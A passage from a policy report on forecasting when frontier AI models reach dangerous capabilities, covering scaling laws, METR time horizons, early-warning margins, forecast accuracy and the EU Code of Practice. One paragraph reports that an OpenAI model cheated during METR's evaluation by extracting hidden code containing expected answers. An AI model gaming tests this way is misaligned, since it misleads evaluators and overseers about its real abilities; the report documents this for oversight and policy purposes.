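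Reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for success at tasks, follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shape:

R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the success rate, R<sub>0</sub> its starting value and A its ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which half the gain has been reached, and B sets the steepness. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve flattens only at more compute than most training runs reach, so several research groups instead fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both the line and the S-curve fit past results almost perfectly, but the line keeps rising while the S-curve levels off at A, and a developer still on the rising part of the curve can't tell from the fit which is right. Predictions were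 reliable up to twice the compute in math, but less so in coding and planning, the skills that matter for cyberattacks and autonomy.

### Trends in benchmark scores

A scaling law works within one way of building models. To forecast across several generations, a developer can use benchmarks, which are standard tests that many models have taken. No single benchmark lasts long enough, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, solves this by placing many benchmarks on one scale, using models that took more than one of them. Each model gets a general ability θ, and each test gets a difficulty b and a steepness a. An S-shaped curve then links ability to the expected score:

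score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

The developer estimates θ for past models, plots it against their release dates, and extends the line to predict the ability of future models. It then uses the curve to convert that prediction into a score on the test it cares about. Although the ability estimates don't use release dates, Epoch AI found that they rose roughly in a straight line over time, which makes the trend easy to extend.

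The two laboratory scores on the January form, 58% and 71%, illustrate the shape of the curve. Between them, the exponent a(θ − b) rises from 0.32 to 0.90. Two more rises of the same size would give scores of 81% and 89%, so each equal gain in ability adds fewer points than the last. Equal gains also add few points at the bottom of the curve. On a far harder test with the same steepness, where the current model scores 1%, the same three gains would give scores of 1.8%, 3.1% and 5.3%. A developer that sees a score move from 1% to 2% has little basis for predicting when it will reach 50%, because random error could easily be as large as the change.

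The slope of the line is another source of error. In April, Anthropic (2026) used an internal version of Epoch's index to assess Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. An online guide to the assessment explains, under *Epoch AI*, that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. According to the guide's *Overview*, Anthropic found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the bend in the line. A gain that took a year at the old pace would take six and a half months at the lower figure and under three at the higher. Officials who received only the resulting date would not know that it depended on this choice.

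### Trends in task length

METR's time horizon expresses a model's capability in human working time, which officials can understand, instead of test scores. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays experts to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

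Horizons have grown exponentially, so the forecast is a matter of counting doublings. If the horizon is H<sub>0</sub> at date t<sub>0</sub> and doubles every d months, then

H(t) = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)/d</sup>

Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and the company wants to know when a model will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. A tenfold increase is log<sub>2</sub>(10) ≈ 3.32 doublings, which would take about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 23 months if it doubles every seven.

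Published estimates support both doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, gives three figures, depending on how far back the fit goes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's fit as it stood in October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks cyber tasks separately. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that its estimated doubling time had dropped from 8 months in November to 4.7 in February. AISI uses a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time.

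| Trend | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Software, models since 2019 (METR, January 2026) | 196 days | 21 months |
| Software, models since 2023 (METR, January 2026) | 131 days | 14 months |
| Software, models since 2024 (METR, January 2026) | 89 days | 10 months |
| Software, models since 2023 (Metavert, October 2026) | 129 days (range 104 to 158) | 14 months |
| Cyber (AISI, November 2025) | 8 months | 27 months |
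| Cyber, models since late 2024 (AISI, February 2026) | 4.7 months | 16 months |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's figures also depend on how much computing it lets a model use on each task, which it capped at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a cap of 50 million, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. For models of the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low cap hides success on the tasks that matter most for the forecast. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns that low-budget tests may miss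 abilities that appear only at larger budgets. A forecast about cyberattacks should therefore state the budget, and the right one is probably what a serious attacker could afford.

The starting point H<sub>0</sub> is now the weakest part of the calculation. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had previously tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, excluding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. With a four-month doubling time, the 160-hour mark would be 15 months away on the first figure and less than 5 months away on the second, while on the third the model had already passed it.

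Better treatment of cheating would not fully fix this, because METR has too few long tasks. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take. A developer could build longer tasks, but it would have to pay experts for weeks of work on each one, and the models it is forecasting may be only months away.

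The forecast date also depends on how reliable the model must be. For the recent models that Metavert lists, the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter to a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes 2 to 3.3 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, a model that finishes a given task 80% of the time arrives 8 to 13 months after one that finishes it 50% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught may need only the less reliable model.

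METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a fair reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

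### Early-warning tests

Forecasts based on trend lines can become wrong without warning when progress speeds up. A developer can guard against this by testing for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the reasoning behind companies' safety plans. Experts identify how a future model could cause harm and which precursor abilities it would need first, then design proxy tasks to test for those abilities. If a model succeeds at these tasks, the company pauses training or release until it has better safeguards.

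The company must decide how far below the danger level to put the alarm. The distance has to cover the progress that models make between two tests and while the company prepares its safeguards, plus the error in the test itself:

margin ≥ monthly progress × (months between tests + months to prepare) + test error

In the pathogen example, the danger level is a trial ratio of 2. Suppose the ratio rises by 0.1 a month, the company tests every two months, its safeguards take three months to build, and the trial could be off by 0.1. The margin is then five months of progress plus the trial error, or 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which puts the alarm at 1.4, just above the current model's 1.3. If progress doubled to 0.2 a month, the margin would be 1.1 and the alarm would be at 0.9. Since a ratio of 1 means the model gives no help, the alarm would go off even for a harmless model, and the company would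 have to test more often or build the safeguards in advance.

If an early-warning test has raised no alarm and its margin is right, the dangerous model is at least five months away. That is less precise than a date but still useful to a government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes related practices among its members. Many developers decide in advance how large a rise in scores, or how much time, will trigger deeper testing, however far away the threshold seems. Some allow extra room for better prompts and tools that outsiders may find after release, or give test results an expiry date.

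Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the margin can be justified, because nobody can show that the precursor must come first or that the gap is wide enough. A third factor may produce both abilities at the same time. They concede that a model will probably learn basic programming well before it can write code with a hidden back door. But AISI saw a sizable jump between two versions of the same model, with no new release in between. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Testing only once per model would not have detected this jump.

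They propose that developers publish the assumptions behind such tests, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the assumptions do not hold up. Requiring a halt demands much more of developers than requiring a report. Listing the assumptions would take little work, though, and a forecast is hard to check without such a list.

### Expert judgment and pooled forecasts

Someone still has to decide which trend to trust, how much a new training method will matter, and what probability to report. A company can leave these decisions to one senior researcher or run a structured forecasting exercise. In such an exercise, a coordinator writes a question with a fixed definition and deadline. Each forecaster gives a probability and reasons in private, so that junior staff don't just repeat the head of research. The forecasters then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates,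 and the coordinator combines the results.

The combined forecast depends on the rule a company uses to combine individual estimates. If three forecasters say 5%, 30% and 40%, the average is 25% and the median is 30%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%, produces about 20%. A company should choose its rule before it sees the estimates.

Adding forecasters reduces error less than people expect, because they rely on the same evidence. If their errors were independent, the average of ten people's forecasts would have about a third of one person's typical error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would have 80% of one person's typical error (the square root of 0.6 + 0.4/10). Colleagues who look at the same internal test results are probably closer to the second case. Outsiders would make the group more diverse, but they need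 access to the evidence, and companies will want them to keep it confidential. The European code allows developers to take pooled forecasts into account.

Pooled forecasts are good at turning a disputed trend into probabilities. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave an 18% chance of less than 3 months, a 52% chance of 3 to 4.5 months and a 5% chance of more than 7 months. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, so those odds imply an 18% chance that horizons grow tenfold in under 10 months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 23 months. This is close to the probability distribution that a capability forecast should contain, although it leaves out the uncertainty about the starting point.

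A public market would not work for the pathogen question, because only the company and perhaps the government would see the results of the trial that settles it. The Frontier Model Forum uses expert judgment mainly where there is little direct evidence, and adds safety margins for the uncertainty. It calls projecting how abilities will develop an "emerging practice" and says readers should treat the projections as "indicative only". Its members have an interest in playing down what they can predict, but the errors in the trend lines support its caution.

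### From test scores to real-world harm

All these methods forecast performance on a test, but a government needs to know about harm. The gap between the two is wide in biology. AISI tested people with doctorates or similar experience, who got 48% of chemistry questions and 38% of biology questions right. By the end of 2025, the best models scored far above the biology figure. AISI still considers knowledge "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give. A developer that had correctly forecast that models would beat experts on biology questions would have given officials little information about who could make a pathogen.

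Cyber tests are closer to the real activity but still simpler. AISI's simulated attacks take place on small networks that nobody defends, and the model starts with access to them. Epoch AI's study of Mythos pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks, but most measure how well a model exploits a flaw, while a real attacker must find one first. METR reports a similar problem in software, where models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

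The January forecast shows how much this step contributes to the uncertainty. Suppose the company's scaling law gives a 90% chance that the August model will score at least 80% on the laboratory questions. Its biologists estimate a 55% chance that a model with such a score doubles novices' success, and a 5% chance if the score is lower. The forecast is then 0.90 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.50. If the company knew for certain that the model would reach 80%, the forecast would rise only to 55%. But if different biologists estimated 30% or 80% instead of 55%, the forecast would be 28% or 73%. A better scaling law would therefore hardly help this company, which needs to know how much a model that scores 80% helps novices with laboratory work.

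The most direct way to find out is to use both the questions and the trial on the same models and compare how the results change from model to model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar approach, using simulations of a whole threat to decide which scores on simpler tests should cause concern. Such trials are slow and expensive, and each generation of models adds only one point to the graph. The developer in the example has one point so far, a ratio of 1.3 at a score of 58%, which is not enough to fit a line.

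## How accurate capability forecasts have been

Developers have published very few forecasts that anyone could later check. Most of the evidence about accuracy comes from forecasts by outsiders, who predicted test scores, risk ratings and the pace of AI research with much less information than developers have.

### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about what AI models would be able to do by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results on five benchmarks.

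| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

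Respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They did worst on Cybench, the benchmark that comes closest to measuring a dangerous capability. According to Epoch AI, some did not extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores.

An error of 20 points looks more serious when converted into time. On the S-shaped curve that links ability to test scores, models improved almost twice as much over the year as the median forecast implied. At a steady rate of improvement, they would have passed 62% in early July, about six months before the forecast date.

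Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cyber, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in CBRN. All three ratings rose. Answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better, though three questions are too few to judge by. On CBRN, many respondents doubted that models could give novices real help, but GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

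Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even so, they underestimated progress in hacking and biology. Those who expected such machines sooner were no more accurate than the rest. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second round of the survey, but the questions concern the end of 2026, so nobody can grade the answers yet.

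### Opposite errors in biology

In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

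The same experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most of them predicted that AI would reach this level at least five years later than it did.

A second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite error. It tested forecasts of a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. One group had only the internet. The other could also use the AI models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the trial, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would finish all three tasks.

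| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The medians for all 77 forecasters imply a success ratio of 2.25, which would cross the threshold of 2 on the January form. The actual ratio was 0.8, but it is based on about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The January form has a similar weakness. If its 100 novices were split evenly and succeeded at the same low rate, about three would finish without the model, and the result would depend on whether six or seven finished with it. A developer would need many more participants or an easier task to get a reliable result.

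The virology test and the laboratory trial used models from the same few months. Forecasters expected models to beat virologists on test questions years later than they did, and greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast posted online, predicted that models would be able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons by late 2025. The prediction was right if OpenAI's risk rating is taken as decisive, but the Active Site trial does not support it, although the trial's models were a few months older.

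After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, given how badly the other group underestimated progress on the virology test.

It is also unclear whose forecasts a government should prefer. In the trial, superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well in an earlier tournament, based on forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In June 2026 it repeated a question from the panel's first round for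 the first time, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains. Asking the same people again shows how quickly their views change.

### What OpenAI predicted about its own models

In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach "High" in biology, the level at which a model gives novices real help. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it gave such help. In December it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that area.

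Both statements proved correct, but they gave only one and two months' notice, too little for a government to do much. Neither included a probability or a final date, so they would have been hard to prove wrong. OpenAI also decided for itself when its models had reached the level, which makes these statements weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a forecast about a test that somebody else runs.

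Dario Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about biological attacks gave two or three years' notice, but it was too vague to score for accuracy. His warning and OpenAI's statements are too few to show whether developers forecast better than outsiders.

### Forecasts that changed within months

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

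Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 20, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Cotra's first median forecast was therefore too low, but the top of her range was about right. Her March revision looks too high unless that length more than doubles in the last six weeks of the year.

Much of the error came from the choice of trend. Cotra calculates that 5 hours would grow to about 16 hours by the end of 2026 at the doubling time since 2019, 43 at the doubling time since 2024, and 54 at the doubling time for 2025 alone. She concludes that one year of data would have given her a better forecast than seven. This is because progress had sped up, and using only the latest year would predict capabilities too early if progress returned to its older pace.

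The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts even more. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many specific predictions about AI progress through 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's own median date for human-level AI moved from 2027 to the end of 2029.

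The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident". Even Kokotajlo, who expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers soonest, gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

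The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but the threshold requires a comparison over at least three generations of models.

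Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 estimate also puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although nine months earlier they had judged the scenario too fast overall. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure at the low end would give much less reason for such a large revision. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

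### Where the errors come from

Forecasts that extend a trend can be wrong because the trend changes pace. On Epoch AI's pooled cyber benchmarks, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Even a perfect extension of that trend would have predicted a model this good at exploiting software flaws in November 2026, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

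A trend can also seem steady only because of the units used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extrapolated from the period when models were making the easier gains could expect later gains too soon.

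Tests can also understate what a model can do. Early comparisons made Mythos Preview look little better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks, because some testers had used a weaker early version of it and both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests. According to Epoch AI, the gap became clear once researchers had the stronger version and newer, harder tests. A forecast based on the older tests would have started from too low a level and predicted too late a date.

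Software tasks have the same problem. METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the longest tasks at least some of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

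METR's estimates of how long tasks take people add further uncertainty. For tasks that people completed, METR averages the times of only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would move the forecast date by nearly five months.

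Finally, a threshold may be a poor measure of harm, as with the virology test and the Active Site trial. The evidence on finding software flaws is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI counted newly recorded serious flaws at 21 organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. A forecast that "AI will triple the number of serious flaws found" would have come true in May.

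But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so companies may have searched harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, and probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

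### Late warnings and false alarms

When a forecast serves as a warning, predicting a dangerous model too late is usually worse than predicting it too early. If the model arrives a year before the forecast date, officials may have nothing ready. If it arrives a year after, they have spent money too soon and may trust the next forecast less.

Tests that are too easy or too restricted hide part of what a model can do, so forecasts based on them predict capabilities too late. Changes in the pace of progress can cause errors in either direction. They made the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* too early, but most of the misses in 2026 were too late. In biology, poor thresholds have mostly caused premature alarm, because models passed a test before anyone could show that they helped novices in a laboratory. Alarm could also come too late, for instance if a model helped people with some training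 more than it helped the novices in the trial.

Officials can partly compensate by planning around the early end of the range. In Cotra's January forecast, that meant preparing for a 40-hour horizon, her 80th percentile, instead of 24 hours. The developer in the pathogen example gives a 5% chance by June 30 and 50% by August 31, so officials could plan the cheapest preparations around the June date. If such 5% estimates are accurate, the capability will not have arrived by the early date in 19 cases out of 20. Acting too early that often may be acceptable for a meeting with DNA synthesis companies, but not for an order to stop training a model.

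### Whether the record can support a legal duty

Given this record, critics have good reason to call these forecasts too unreliable to base legal duties on. Experts' forecasts for the virology test were years too late, and virologists made the worst predictions about the laboratory trial. The AI Futures Project became more confident three months before making its largest revision of the year. If a law required expensive safeguards whenever the forecast chance of a dangerous capability within two years passed 50%, a company's obligations could depend on which months of data its staff used to fit a trend.

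Defenders of a reporting requirement can answer that a range with stated assumptions is still more useful than no notice, and some evidence supports them. The 2025 survey's forecasts did well on most benchmarks, and Cotra's first range barely included the result. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the time horizons themselves were uncertain. A government could therefore learn roughly how fast models are improving even when it cannot be sure of their current level.

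Regular updates also limit the damage from a wrong assumption about pace. Suppose a developer predicts in January that a capability is 24 months away, but progress is twice as fast as it assumed, so the capability arrives after 12. Without updates, the predicted date would be a year too late. If the developer measures its models again every three months, it will report 18 months remaining in April, 12 in July and 6 in October, even if it never changes its assumption about pace. By April, officials could see that the estimate had fallen by six months in three months, so the assumption was probably wrong. This works only if progress is gradual and the tests can detect it. Quarterly updates would not help much with a jump like the one in Mythos Preview, a single model that was seven months ahead of trend.

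Critics have a stronger case against rules that impose safeguards or halt development solely because of a forecast than against a duty to submit one. Under such a duty, a company with an honest but wrong forecast would only have to explain and revise it.

Developers might also forecast more accurately than this record suggests, because the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts came from inside Anthropic. The company redacted most of what METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A government with the power to demand forecasts could ask for that evidence too. The evidence might still not give it a precise date, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

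## The European duty to estimate when a model will reach a higher risk tier

The European Union already asks frontier developers for capability forecasts through a voluntary code, which gives companies a way to comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the act but not simply for breaking the code, so the force of the forecasting commitment depends on how closely the code is connected to the act.

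### From the act to the code

Article 55 of the AI Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duty most relevant to forecasting is to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing a model. The best argument for reading a forecast into this duty is that a company can hardly prepare for a risk without some idea of when it will arrive. But the article doesn't mention dates or specify a method of assessment.

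The *Code of Practice* supplies a method. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the forecasting commitment. Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

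*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and other chairs, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. Breaking the code is not automatically illegal either. If a signatory never produced a forecast, the Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the act itself, for instance by failing to assess its risks properly, and that argument is untested.

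A company may also withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A stricter forecasting commitment would therefore need the companies' consent again.

The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The act allows fines of the same size for refusing a formal request for information or giving a misleading answer. For models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025,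 enforcement starts in August 2027 (European Commission, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

### What signatories agree to estimate

Under Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the safety and security chapter, each signatory commits to estimate in its safety framework when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier any of its existing models has reached. A systemic risk tier is a defined level of risk, much like a capability threshold in a company's own framework. The signatory makes a separate estimate for each risk it has defined tiers for.

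The company estimates when it will first have the model, which may be months before the model goes on sale. In the pathogen example, that date is August, when theft becomes possible, not November.

Signatories may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. They have to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. But the measure sets no minimum precision, so a company could write "between three months and five years", list some uncertainties and arguably comply.

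The AI Office's one argument against such an answer is that a five-year range is not state of the art. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, and Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Officials could reasonably make this argument if other companies submitted probability distributions based on scaling laws and trials.

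A harder problem is that companies define their own tiers, so a company that wanted to look safe could space them widely. Suppose the pathogen developer's trial ratio is 1.3 and rises by 0.1 a month. The company will estimate that the next tier is 7 months away if that tier starts at a ratio of 2, and 37 months away if it starts at 5, although the model and its rate of improvement are the same. Officials would need to read the tier's definition before looking at the estimated date.

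The measure also covers only the next tier, so a company whose model has crossed the novice threshold forecasts the one above it, while a competitor with a weaker model may still be forecasting the novice threshold. Once a model reaches the top tier its developer has defined, the developer has nothing to forecast until it defines another. OpenAI came close to this position in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level for cyber capabilities. The code's requirement for at least one tier that the model has not reached is meant to prevent this gap, but a good definition takes time to write, and the company would be writing it when its models were most worrying.

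Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues list forecasts of general trends, such as compute use and algorithmic efficiency, among the ways to gather information about a risk. Whenever signatories review their frameworks, they must also consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. Officials could use this material to check a company's assumptions, but not to find out when a model will be able to do something dangerous.

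### Who sees the estimate, and when

Signatories give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. The act's confidentiality rules then apply. Under the code, the AI Office will understand information about future developments as "subject to change". This matters for forecasts because a company can be fined for misleading the Commission. An honest estimate that turns out wrong should not count as misleading, but one that contradicted the company's internal estimate might.

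The deadline for the framework depends on a different notice, which companies must send to the Commission when a model will exceed the act's compute threshold. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. If a newcomer sent the notice on February 15 for a model due to finish training in August, it would have to confirm its framework by March 15. The AI Office would see the estimate about a week later, roughly five months before training ended.

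For established companies, which already have frameworks, the update schedule matters more. They review their frameworks at least every 12 months, counted from the date a model goes on the market. This is slow compared with the pace of AI progress, and a wrong assumption could go uncorrected for most of a year.

The code requires an earlier review if the company has reasonable grounds to think its framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model is likely to develop "materially changed capabilities". A surprising test result should therefore lead to a new estimate before the annual review. But the company decides whether a result is surprising enough to require one, so a fixed quarterly update would be easier for the AI Office to enforce.

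Each new version of the framework comes with a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. Officials who keep the old versions can see how often a company has moved its forecast dates, and whether it moved them earlier or later, as long as it hasn't redefined the tiers.

### The separate notice about compute

Article 52 of the AI Act requires something like a forecast from signatories and non-signatories alike. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies can calculate a training run's compute in advance, so the notice is due before the model exists.

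This is a prediction only of how much computing the training will use. If the pathogen developer removed virology papers from its training data, it would be much less likely to have a dangerous model in August, but its notice under Article 52 would be almost the same because the amount of computing would barely change.

The Commission can receive capability forecasts indirectly. The act lets a company argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. If the company makes this argument before training ends, it has to predict what the finished model will be able to do. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafters said they wanted the Commission to create a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. The more companies use such a procedure, the more forecasts the Commission will receive,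 though all of them will come from companies trying to show that a model does not pose systemic risk.

The Commission can also apply the Article 55 duties to a model below the compute threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel that advises the Commission can alert it by simple majority, after which the Commission may demand information, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk. This process can catch models that the compute test misses, but it gives little advance warning if the panel acts only after someone has noticed what a model can do.

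### Companies that did not sign

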